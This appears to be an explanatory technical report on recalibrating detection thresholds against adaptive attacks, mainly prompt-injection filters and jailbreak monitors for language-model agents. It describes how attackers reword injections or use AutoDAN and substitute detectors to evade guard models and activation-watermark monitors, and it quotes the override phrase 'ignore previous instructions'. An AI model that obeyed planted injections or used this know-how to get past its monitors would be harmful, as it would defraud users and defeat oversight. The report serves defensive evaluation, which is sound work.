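# Recalibrating detection thresholds with adversarial examples as a defence against adaptive attacks, and the cost in clean accuracy

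## Detectors, thresholds and attackers who adapt

Recalibrating a detection threshold with adversarial examples is a way to harden a detector against attackers who know that it exists. A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input when the score passes a fixed threshold. Many spam filters and malware scanners work this way, as do many of the filters that companies now place around language models. An attacker who learns how such a filter behaves can search for harmful inputs that score below the threshold. The defender can collect inputs of that kind and use them to choose a stricter threshold, without changing the scoring function. A stricter threshold also flags more ordinary inputs by mistake, and the sizes of both effects depend on details that are easy to get wrong.

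### From a score to an alarm

An agent is a language model that calls tools and acts for a user. Suppose an agent looks up a hotel and gets back a web page in which somebody has planted a sentence telling it to send a deposit to a stranger's account. This is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker never talks to the agent, but controls some text that the agent will read and hopes the agent will take it for an instruction. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, describe a filter that sits between the tool and the agent. It scores each sentence of the returned document from 0 to 1, deletes every sentence whose score exceeds a threshold τ, and passes the rest to the agent in the original order. A detector that runs on the inputs, outputs or internal states of a deployed system is also called a monitor.

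The filter can delete a harmless sentence or let a planted one through, and each error has its own rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs, meaning ordinary inputs that no attacker has altered, that the detector flags. The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of attack inputs that it flags, and one minus the detection rate is the miss rate. With s(x) for the score of input x:

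FPR(τ) = share of benign inputs with s(x) > τ

TPR(τ) = share of attack inputs with s(x) > τ

The FPR is measured only on benign inputs, so when attacks are rare, even a low FPR can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If one sentence in 10,000 is an attack and the filter catches every attack at an FPR of 1%, then in a million sentences it rightly deletes 100 and wrongly deletes about 10,000. Security work therefore concentrates on low rates. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), which studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), uses 1% as its deployment setting and keeps 5% for comparison with earlier papers. Even a low rate per sentence can affect many pages. At 1% per sentence, a harmless page of 50 sentences loses at least one of them about 40% of the time, if the errors are independent.

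Clean accuracy is performance on benign inputs, and it can be measured for the detector or for the whole system. The detector's clean accuracy is the share of benign sentences it does not flag, which is one minus the FPR. The system's clean accuracy is how often the agent completes the user's task with the filter in place and no attacker present. Neither number can substitute for the other, because a filter may delete sentences the agent never needed or the one sentence it did need, such as the one giving a price.

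When τ is lowered, the FPR and the detection rate each rise or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this, with the FPR on the horizontal axis, the detection rate on the vertical axis and one point for each possible threshold. Its shape depends on score separation, which is how little the score distributions of benign and attack inputs overlap. If they don't overlap, some threshold flags every attack and no benign inputs. If they coincide, the curve is the diagonal and the detector does no better than flagging inputs at random. For a given population of attacks, the scoring function determines the curve and the threshold picks a point on it. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but that area averages over thresholds that nobody would deploy, and Tehabsim and colleagues warn that a detector with a large area can still miss most attacks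 of a particular kind at a low FPR.

### Setting the threshold from benign scores

Someone has to check a detector's scores before a score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% probability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for setting detection thresholds, points out that how a threshold affects the false alarm rate is usually unclear until the system is running. By then, operators are already spending time investigating the alarms and increasingly ignoring them.

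The remedy is to set the threshold from data, which requires three separate datasets. The developer fits the scoring function on a training set, uses a held-out calibration set only to set the threshold, and measures the finished detector's performance on a test set that played no part in either step. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the split between training and calibration for the general problem of detecting unusual inputs. The split is needed because the scoring function has been fitted to the training examples, so their scores are a poor guide to the scores of new inputs. The same reasoning rules out testing on the calibration set. If the developer picks the threshold τ so that 1% of the calibration sentences exceed it, a test on those sentences is guaranteed to give 1%, which is no evidence about any other sentence.

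Developers usually set the threshold at a percentile of benign scores. For a target FPR of 1%, they run the filter on a calibration set of benign sentences and put the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the exact rule, which includes a small correction for finite samples. With n calibration scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting from the smallest. For 1,000 sentences and α = 0.01, that is the 991st score, which leaves nine above it. The formula uses n+1 because it counts the new sentence along with the calibration sentences. If the new sentence comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the joint ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the threshold,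 so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%. With fewer than 99 benign examples, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so no finite threshold guarantees a 1% rate.

The guarantee has two conditions. First, it is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. Bates and colleagues stress that a developer with a single unlucky set can end up with a detector whose real FPR is well off target. With 1,000 calibration examples, the real rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around the intended 1%. Second, the guarantee holds only for inputs that resemble the calibration data, so a threshold set on curated prompts has no guaranteed FPR on real users' messages.

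This rule uses no attack inputs. The percentile fixes the false alarm rate but not the detection rate. Some researchers defend this as the only workable choice. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which proposes a detector for tampered images, sets its threshold from clean images alone, on the grounds that nobody knows what attacks will look like in deployment.

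### Attackers and what they know

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. For images the definition is often geometric. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls an input x′ adversarial if its distance from a natural input x is small and the classifier gets x′ wrong. Text has no equally natural distance, so the attacker has to preserve the effect instead. A reworded injection is useless unless the agent still sends the money. To succeed against the hotel filter, a sentence must therefore score τ or less and still make the agent obey. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve both. It can be far below the miss rate, because a sentence reworded until it passes the filter may be so mangled that the agent ignores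 it.

A static attack is designed without regard to the detector it is tested on. It is usually a fixed list of injections that worked on an earlier system and that evaluators reuse across papers. An adaptive attack is designed to escape a particular detector, using knowledge of it or feedback from it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that an adaptive attacker worth testing against also devotes considerable resources to searching for a successful attack. The distinction depends on how the attacker arrived at the input, so the same sentence can be a static attack on one filter and an adaptive attack on another.

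Adaptive attackers differ in what they can see. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, separated adversaries with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of a detector, while NIST and Nasr and colleagues sort them by access to the model. Applied to the filter, the levels come out roughly like this:

| The attacker has | What the attacker can do | Common name |
|---|---|---|
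| No idea that a filter exists | Write an injection that works on the bare agent | Zero knowledge |
| Only the outcome of each attempt | Submit rewordings until one works | Black-box, decision-based |
| The score of each attempt | Keep every rewording that lowers the score | Black-box, score-based |
| The design and training recipe, without the trained weights | Train a substitute filter, beat it, and reuse the results | Limited knowledge, gray-box |
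| The weights and everything else | Compute which changes lower the score fastest | Perfect knowledge, white-box |

An attacker who sees only outcomes can still evade a detector. NIST reports that recent techniques can evade classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Liu and colleagues assume this type of attacker, who doesn't know the scoring function or τ but can try injections on the defended agent. When an injection fails, the attacker can't tell whether the filter deleted the sentence or the agent read it and did nothing.

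Keeping the threshold τ secret gives little protection. If an attacker can see scores and outcomes, and one sentence passes at 0.70 while the filter deletes another at 0.75, the attacker knows that τ lies between those scores. An attacker who sees only outcomes doesn't need to know τ at all. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the attacker knows every threshold in use.

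A description of an attacker must also state a budget, and the papers set different ones. Nasr and colleagues allow large amounts of computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how tedious it is to break. Hashmi and colleagues limit both the attacker's computation and the size of the change to each image. They argue that a visible edit would alter what the picture shows, and that an attacker with unlimited computation defeats any detector of this kind. Each budget is reasonable for its purpose, but a detection rate measured against the more limited attacker cannot be assumed to hold against the less limited one.

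### The proposal

Recalibration means setting a new threshold on a changed calibration set without changing the model. The defender produces inputs of the kind an adaptive attacker would use against the detector, labels them as attacks and adds them to the calibration set. The defender then replaces the old threshold with one computed from the enlarged set, strict enough to flag most of those examples. Hashmi and colleagues make both ideas explicit design goals for their system, which certifies photographs as authentic. They require thresholds set on attacked samples as well as clean ones, and they want to handle new image generators by recalibrating, without retraining.

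Their paper uses "positive" in the opposite sense from this report. A positive there is an image certified as authentic, so their false positive rate is the share of generated images that the system wrongly certifies. For a detector of fakes, that is the miss rate. Tightening means flagging more in both systems, but it raises their threshold, because authentic images score high, and lowers τ in the text filter.

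Adding attack examples to the calibration set doesn't change the threshold if the developer still sets it at the 99th percentile of the benign scores, because those scores stay the same. The rule has to change to take the attack scores into account. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.80, and the developer generates 200 reworded injections that still work on the agent and score between 0.55 and 0.78. A new rule might require the filter to catch 90% of them, which might lower the threshold to 0.60. The filter would then also delete every harmless sentence that scores between 0.60 and 0.80. The loss in clean accuracy depends on how many such sentences there are, which could be almost none or a great many.

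The appeal of recalibration is mostly practical. The established alternative is adversarial training, which retrains the model with attack examples added to its training data. NIST counts it among the few defences that have proved resilient, but notes that it is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Recalibration changes only the detection threshold, which an operator can do in minutes once the attack examples exist. The operator can use stored scores to check beforehand which past inputs the new threshold would have flagged, and can restore the old value if users complain. Even a customer who bought the detector and sees only its scores can recalibrate it.

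To count as a defence, the new threshold must stop attacks other than those used to set it. It was chosen to catch 90% of the 200 calibration injections, so that detection rate doesn't show how well it works on others. Held-out injections from the same generator are a fairer test, but still a static one, because they were made to evade a threshold of 0.80 rather than the new one. The most important test is to give the attacker the recalibrated filter and let them search for new attacks against it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates injections against whatever defence is deployed, makes this argument about detectors strengthened by adversarial training, since the attacker can rerun the same loop against the new version. The argument applies at least as strongly when only the detector's threshold has changed.

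To find out how much recalibration reduces clean accuracy, the defender has to measure the FPR at the new threshold on benign inputs that resemble real traffic and were not used to set it, and then check whether the agent still finishes its users' tasks. If a report of "no loss of accuracy" skips any of these checks, the result may reflect how accuracy was measured more than how the filter performs.

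Even a good result holds only for the attacks that the defender thought to generate. Hashmi and colleagues limit the claim for their own thresholds to bounded changes to an image, and they concede that a stronger search or a new class of attack may get past them. They propose recalibrating again in response. This works as long as there is a gap between the attack scores and most of the benign scores.

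## What moving a threshold can and cannot gain

When a defender lowers a detector's threshold from τ₀ to τ₁, the detector starts flagging the inputs that score between those two values, and nothing else about it changes. The benign inputs in that band are the cost and the attacks in it are the gain:

rise in FPR = share of benign inputs with τ₁ < s(x) ≤ τ₀

rise in detection rate = share of attack inputs with τ₁ < s(x) ≤ τ₀

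Recalibration doesn't change how the scoring function ranks inputs, so for a given population of attacks, it only moves the detector to another point on the same ROC curve. If no point on that curve combines a tolerable false positive rate with a useful detection rate, no calibration set will produce one.

### A detector with little separation

Suppose the scores of benign inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). (The scale doesn't matter, because stretching or shifting all the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged.) The scores of static attacks follow N(4,1). The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, the 99th percentile of the benign scores, which gives an FPR of 1% and catches 95% of the static attacks. If an attacker then rewords injections so that their scores follow N(1.5,1) and they still work on the agent, the same threshold catches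 20% of them.

A threshold of 0.22 catches 90% of the rewordings the defender collects, but 41% of benign inputs also score above it. If the attacker could lower the scores to N(0.5,1) with further rewording, this threshold would catch only 61%, and getting back to 90% would raise the false positive rate to 78%.

| Threshold | FPR | Detection, attacks at N(4,1) | Detection, attacks at N(1.5,1) | Detection, attacks at N(0.5,1) |
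|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.22 | 41% | over 99.9% | 90% | 61% |
| −0.78 | 78% | over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As the threshold falls, each added point of FPR also gains less detection. The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the density of attack scores there divided by the density of benign scores. For the attacks at N(1.5,1), the slope is about 11 at the old threshold, so the first small step down gains about 11 points of detection for each point of FPR. The slope falls to 1 at a threshold of 0.75. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.22 adds 19 points of FPR and 13 points of detection.

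### An upper limit for every threshold

A short argument shows how much any threshold could achieve. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For attack scores and benign scores:

TV = maximum over sets A of [P(attack score in A) − P(benign score in A)]

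The scores above a threshold τ form one such set. The attack scores fall in it with probability TPR(τ), and the benign scores with probability FPR(τ). The difference between these two numbers can't exceed the maximum over all sets, so for every τ:

TPR(τ) − FPR(τ) ≤ TV

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies this inequality to detectors of machine-written text. To catch 90% of such text at an FPR of 1%, a detector needs a total variation distance of at least 0.89, so the two distributions can overlap by at most 11%. The paper also constructs a case in which a detector reaches the limit exactly, so no smaller limit holds in general. On a ROC plot, the line of slope 1 that just touches the best possible test's curve from above crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the total variation distance. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses this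 geometric interpretation for attacks on the privacy of generated data.

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means d apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). The detection rate can exceed the FPR by at most this distance. In the worked example, the distance is 0.95 for the static attacks, 0.55 for the first adaptive attacks and 0.20 for the second. Catching 90% of attacks at N(1.5,1) therefore requires an FPR of at least 35%, and the actual FPR is 41%. The bound is loose at low FPRs. At an FPR of 1%, it allows a detection rate of up to 56%, but the actual rate is 20%. A defender can use the bound to rule out a target, but not to show that the target is achievable.

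The distance between the score distributions is never larger than the distance between the input distributions, because a score can discard information about an input but can't add any. The distance between the score distributions limits what recalibration can gain. A better scoring function could in principle approach the limit set by the inputs, but that limit is hard to estimate. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* describes estimating total variation between text distributions from finite samples as extremely challenging. For one-dimensional scores, plotting the ROC curve is usually enough to estimate the distance.

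The difference between the two limits can be large in practice, even without an attacker. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for games and other tasks, together with runtime checks that should raise an alarm when the program's assumptions stop holding. They then changed the environment so that the programs failed. The checks written by the coding agent Codex missed 52% of the failures in the game Seaquest and 64% in a simulated computing service. Each check counted how often events contradicted its assumption, and no threshold on that count gave a usable alarm. A one-line rule that watched the program's success count missed only 7% and 8% of the same failures. Cao and colleagues also kept the programs unchanged and added checks on other quantities in the execution records. Most of the misses disappeared, even when they chose the 32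 additions at random, so the records contained evidence of failure that the count of contradictions didn't preserve.

### How attack examples affect the threshold

Whether attack examples move the threshold at all depends on the rule that turns a calibration set into a threshold.

Examples labelled as attacks have no effect on a threshold set by a benign-percentile rule. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector of adversarial images, uses this rule. It keeps the scoring function fixed and uses 5,000 clean images to set the threshold for a nominal FPR of 5%. On 5,000 other clean images the FPR was 5.58%, a difference that sampling error can explain. New benign data does affect the threshold. When the kind of clean image changed, recomputing the threshold on images of the new kind brought the FPR back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases tested. If a developer using this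 rule adds attack examples and reports that clean accuracy was unchanged, that result was guaranteed, because the detector is the same as before.

A developer can instead require the threshold to catch a fixed share of the attack examples, as in the worked example, and accept the resulting FPR. Hashmi and colleagues use a rule of this type for their certificates of authenticity. They set one threshold from the scores of unaltered generated images, attack the same images, and set a stricter threshold from the new scores. For images from the generator SD3-Medium, the threshold rose from 0.0365 to 0.038, and the share of wrongly certified images stayed within 1% under the same attack. Authentic photographs that score between those two values are no longer certified.

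Setting a threshold to catch a fixed share of attacks can also mislead when the calibration set mixes different attacks. Suppose the developer pools 1,000 static attacks, with scores distributed as N(4,1), and 100 adaptive ones, with scores distributed as N(1.5,1), and sets the threshold to catch 90% of the pool. The resulting threshold of 2.18 catches 97% of the static attacks but only 25% of the adaptive ones, so the developer meets the target while missing three quarters of the attacks that prompted the recalibration.

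Other developers minimise a weighted cost, such as

cost(τ) = c₁ × (benign inputs flagged) + c₂ × (attacks missed)

with both counts taken over the calibration set. The minimum usually lies where the density of attack scores, divided by the density of benign scores, equals c₁/c₂ times the number of benign examples per attack example. The mix of examples therefore moves the threshold even if the attacks stay the same. With equal costs, 1,000 benign examples and 100 attacks at N(1.5,1), the best threshold is 2.29, for an FPR of 1.1% and a detection rate of 22%. With 1,000 attacks from the same source it is 0.75, for an FPR of 23% and a detection rate of 77%. Copying each of the original 100 attacks ten times would have nearly the same effect, although it adds no information about attackers. Maximising F1 has the same weakness. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged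 inputs that are really attacks, and that second quantity depends on how many attacks the developer put in. A calibration set with equal numbers of both treats attacks as half of all traffic, unless the developer corrects for it with explicit weights.

The last possibility is an error in which attack examples enter the calibration set labelled as benign. This can happen when a developer takes benign examples from unchecked live traffic. If the threshold is set at a percentile of the benign scores, the attacks' high scores raise it. For example, adding 100 attacks with scores distributed as N(1.5,1) to 1,000 benign examples moves the 99th percentile from 2.33 to about 2.85, and detection of those attacks drops from 20% to 9%. The FPR on real benign inputs also falls, to about 0.2%, so a developer who looks only at clean accuracy would mistake the change for an improvement.

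### Slack

In the worked example, the old threshold already used the full 1% FPR that the developer was willing to accept. Often a threshold produces a lower FPR than the operator could accept, and the difference between the two rates is called slack.

A second detector has benign scores at N(0,1), static attacks at N(8,1) and a threshold of 4. This threshold, halfway between the two means, minimises errors on equal numbers of benign inputs and static attacks. It catches almost every static attack, with an FPR of about 0.003%. If an adaptive attacker lowers the attack scores to N(4,1), detection falls to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 2.72 raises detection of those attacks from 50% to 90%, and raises the FPR from about 0.003% to 0.33%.

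The attack examples account for only part of the gain. If the developer had accepted an FPR of 1% at the start and set the threshold from benign scores alone, the threshold would have been 2.33, and the detector would have caught 95% of the adaptive attacks before anyone had seen one. The examples revealed that the old threshold was poorly placed, but there was already room to move it. The amount of room is worth reporting next to any claim that recalibration causes no loss of clean accuracy.

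Whether the tighter threshold is "nearly free" also depends on how rare attacks are. At one attack in 10,000 sentences, the tightened filter deletes roughly 80 more harmless sentences for each additional attack it catches. That may well be worth it when an attack means a stolen deposit, but the defender should know the figure. A test on 200 harmless sentences can miss this, because about half the time it would show no false alarms at either threshold.

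Tightening the threshold added few false positives because few benign inputs scored between 2.72 and 4, which the defender can check beforehand from stored benign scores. The small increase also depended on the assumption that the attacker's scores stayed at N(4,1). If the attacker had been able to reach N(2,1) with injections that still worked, the new threshold would have caught 24% of them, and restoring 90% detection would have required an FPR of 24%. Stored scores can't show whether the attacker can do this, because it depends on whether the features that raise the score also make the attack work. If the filter reacts to stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", the attacker can drop the phrase and keep the attack. But if it reacts to a sentence on a hotel page asking for a payment to a new account, lowering the score probably means giving up the payment.

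### How far an attacker can reduce the separation

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate how well two classes can still be separated when an attacker may alter each input within a fixed budget. If an input from one class and an input from the other can both become the same altered input, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. They pair off as much of the two distributions as possible in this way. If a share D is left unpaired and the classes are equally common, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is (1 − D)/2. With a budget of zero, D is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and it shrinks as the budget grows. The limit applies to new scoring functions as well as new thresholds. It is somewhat pessimistic for an injection filter, because the theorem lets the attacker alter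 both classes, and someone planting injections normally has no reason to disguise harmless sentences.

Bhagoji and colleagues give an explicit solution for normal distributions, which can be applied to a detector that sees 101 independent features with standard deviation 1. One strong feature has mean 1.5 for attacks and −1.5 for benign inputs, and 100 weak ones have means of 0.2 and −0.2. Without an attacker, the best score weights each feature by its mean and misclassifies 0.6% of inputs. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2, the error rate of the same score rises to 22%. No other threshold on that score does better, because the attack brings both classes equally close to the current one. A score that ignores the weak features misclassifies 9.7% of inputs under attack, but also 6.7% when nobody attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the best classifier depends on the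 attacker's budget, and that this alone creates a trade-off between accuracy on benign inputs and robustness. The developer can't get from the first score to the second by moving a threshold, and has to change the scoring function, for example by retraining it on rewritten injections as Liu and colleagues do.

### Detectors with several thresholds

A detector with one score accepts every input that scores below a threshold, and the defender can only raise or lower that threshold. With two scores and a threshold on each, the accepted region is a rectangle (open at the low end), and the defender can narrow one side while widening the other. This can change the region's shape as well as its size, so the available pairs of true and false positive rates no longer lie on a single ROC curve.

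Suppose both scores are independent and follow N(0,1) on benign inputs, and the detector flags an input when either score passes 2.57. Each threshold produces false alarms on 0.5% of benign inputs, or 1% together. An attacker has lowered the first score's mean to 0.5 but can't get the second's below 3, and both variances are still 1. The detector catches 67% of these attacks, almost entirely through the second score, while the first threshold causes half of the false alarms. If the defender switches off the first threshold and lowers the second to 2.33, detection rises to 75% and the false alarm rate stays at 1%.

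A detector with several thresholds has more room to improve because this gain doesn't require any slack. But the gain assumes that the attacker doesn't change the attack. Once the first threshold is removed, the attacker no longer has to keep the first score low and may find it easier to lower the second.

A second threshold can help even with a single score. An attacker who keeps every rewording that lowers the score may push scores down to N(−3,1), below those of nearly all benign inputs. An upper threshold misses these attacks. Also flagging scores below −2.33 catches 75% of them and raises the FPR by one percentage point, at least until the attacker learns to stop earlier. The certification system of Hashmi and colleagues has one threshold for each known image generator and certifies a photograph only if it passes them all. Each new generator adds a condition, which can only shrink the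 set of photographs the system accepts.

The total variation bound still applies, but to the joint distribution of all the scores, where the distance can be much larger than for any single score. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves a version of this for repeated samples. If a single sample from each source gives a total variation distance of δ, then n independent samples taken together give a distance of at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.2, one sample is nearly useless for detection, but 200 samples give a distance of at least 0.96. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* objects that the sentences of a document often depend on one another, and that a detector may not have many samples to work with. This objection is strong for injections, because the attacker may need to plant only one sentence.

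### Detection compared with classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly are closely equivalent tasks. Researchers have often treated detection as easier, in which case a simple detector with a well-chosen threshold might provide robustness that classifiers lack. In the paper, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly.

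Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an altered input x̂ within ε/2 of x, the classifier runs the detector and returns its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. The search can't fail, because x itself is such a point. The label is correct because any point the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x, where the detector mislabels nothing that it accepts.

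The search would take far too long for practical use, but it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. He therefore argues that a claim of robust detection at distance ε deserves the same scepticism as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. The reverse construction turns a robust classifier into a robust detector at twice the distance, but the detector's accuracy on clean inputs falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

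The theorem also applies to a recalibrated detector, so the defender can use it to check a result that looks too good. The share of inputs on which a detector isn't robust is at most the sum of the FPR, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, if the miss rate covers the worst attack within ε. After tightening, the second detector above has an FPR of 0.33% and a miss rate of 10%, so with an image classifier that has 5% error it would be robust on almost 85% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, that level of robustness to all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel would imply a classifier with 85% accuracy under changes of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without additional data had about 79%. If moving a threshold seems to achieve 85%, it is much more likely that the attack was too weak than that the result is real. Tramèr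 applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed, mainly because most of the evaluations had used only static attacks.

None of this makes robust detection impossible. For defences with provable guarantees on CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a detector that is robust on 37% of images at 8/255 with a classifier that is robust on 39% at 4/255, close to what the theorem predicts. The reduction also does not rule out a detector that withstands attackers with few queries or little computing power, because robustness in the theorem means that no successful alteration exists, however hard to find.

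The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not obey it. Rewordings of an injection have no agreed distance that does, and the hotel filter deletes a planted sentence without having to recover a correct label from it. The reduction is therefore at most an analogy for text filters, and the defender has to attack the filter to find out how low working injections can score.

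## Making the attack examples for the calibration set

A threshold that catches 90% of the attack examples protects only against attacks that get similar scores. The defender has to decide which attacker to imitate, which kinds of attack to include and how many examples of each to make. The defender also has to check that each example still works as an attack, and that the method used to make it can find evasions where they exist.

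### Which attacker to imitate

The defender has the detector's weights and can see every score, so an attacker with perfect knowledge is the easiest one to imitate. Examples made this way give the best available estimate of how low working attacks can score. But if real attackers know much less, a threshold strict enough to catch these examples flags benign inputs unnecessarily. A reasonable compromise is to imitate the strongest attacker that the defender can't rule out for the deployment.

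Attackers are often stronger than defenders assume. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone can download the most widely used guard models, which label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. An attacker can test attack prompts on a local copy until one gets through, and the provider never sees the failed attempts.

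The proposed monitor uses a secret key, which is a random direction in the space of the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. The provider picks the key and fine-tunes the model so that its activations line up with the key when a response breaks the rules and point the other way when it doesn't. The suspicion score is the similarity between the activations and the key. The attacker knows the method and can query the deployed language model without limit, but gets no feedback from the deployed detector. The attacker's best option is to train substitute detectors with other keys and attack those.

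Aremu and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN, a program that evolves text to put in front of a harmful request. The table gives the share of harmful responses each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Monitor | AutoDAN without any detector | AutoDAN against a substitute detector |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| ActProbe (reads activations, no key) | 75% | 93% |
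| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The substitute helped only against ActProbe, where an attacker who trains another probe finds much the same direction. Against the watermark, it made the attack less effective because the search optimised prompts to evade the wrong key. When the key matched, every prompt evaded detection, but only because the researchers had discarded those that didn't.

The watermark's 37% miss rate is less than half that of the next-best monitor under the same attack. But an attacker can use the simpler version of AutoDAN, which the watermark misses 68% of the time. A calibration set built only from the adaptive prompts would put the detection rate at 63%, almost twice the 32% the watermark achieves against the simpler version. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) recommends evaluating any detector against both an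 adaptive attack and a standard one, and a calibration set needs both for the same reason.

### Families, numbers and mix

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method. Tehabsim and colleagues use twelve families of jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes, translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. The deployment determines which families to include. The hotel filter from the earlier sections reads only returned documents, so jailbreaks typed by the user don't belong in its calibration set.

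Defenders tend to use whatever public datasets exist, and the resulting mix may bear little resemblance to the attacks they face. In *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, datasets of direct injections supply 38.5% of the samples, harmful requests and jailbreaks 31.7%, and indirect injections only 12.6%. As with the pooled static and adaptive attacks earlier, a threshold that caught 90% of this mix could still miss almost 80% of the indirect injections. Recording each example's attack family lets the defender check the detection rate for each family. A threshold set on this data would also be untested against the attacks the vendor lists as missing, including those in less common languages and injections that stay in an agent's memory and take effect during a later request.

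The number of examples determines how precisely the defender can estimate the detection rate. With 200 independent examples and a true rate of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and with 50 it is about 4. The hard part is making the examples independent. If the 200 examples are ten injections reworded 20 times each, and rewordings of the same injection get similar scores, the standard error is closer to 9 points.

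Published attack sets often lack variety. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the prompts in one released set shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. They built a replacement with 850 different requests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test on 200 injections, all made from five templates. Results on such a set can show how a detector handles those five templates, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles others.

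Strict selection can also leave very few examples. Aremu and colleagues looked for prompts that evaded four watermark keys at once and found only 16 among 1,000 candidates. Six of the 16 also evaded a fifth key, a rate of 37.5% with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 61%. A threshold set on 16 examples would be just as uncertain.

### Where the attack stops

Most attack programs stop when they succeed. Suppose the hotel filter deletes sentences that score above 0.80, and the defender rewords five injections until each one passes. The last column shows the lowest score the defender can reach by rewording each injection further while it still works on the agent. The scores are invented.

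| Injection | Original score | Score when the attack stops at the first pass | Lowest working score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| E | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

A defender who uses the third column would lower the threshold to 0.75, which catches all five. The attacker then keeps rewording, reaches the scores in the last column, and gets all five past the new threshold. The scores in the third column mostly reflect the old threshold. If the old threshold had been 0.90, the attacker would have stopped just below 0.90 on A, C and E, and would not have needed to reword B and D at all.

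The last column would be the same whatever the old threshold was. To catch four of these five injections, the defender needs a threshold just below 0.58. A threshold that low may delete far too many harmless sentences, but the defender now knows what stopping this attacker requires. A longer search might find injections with lower scores, so the defender should record how long the search ran.

Attacks collected from a live system also don't show what an attacker could do against a stricter filter. An attacker who sees only whether each attempt succeeded has no reason to continue after a success, so the logs fill up with injections that beat the old threshold, some of them narrowly. These attacks are still worth including in the calibration set.

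A related problem arises with image attacks. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) changes the stopping rule so that an attack continues until the classifier is wrong with a chosen confidence. That pushes the attack further towards its goal, which can conflict with lowering a detector's score. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports that images misclassified with high confidence were easier to detect than those that barely crossed the classifier's boundary. In *ML-LOO* (2019), three earlier detectors did poorly when the attack's confidence varied from image to image. The equivalent for injections is to vary how insistent their wording is while pushing the detector's score as low as possible.

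### Attacks that no longer work

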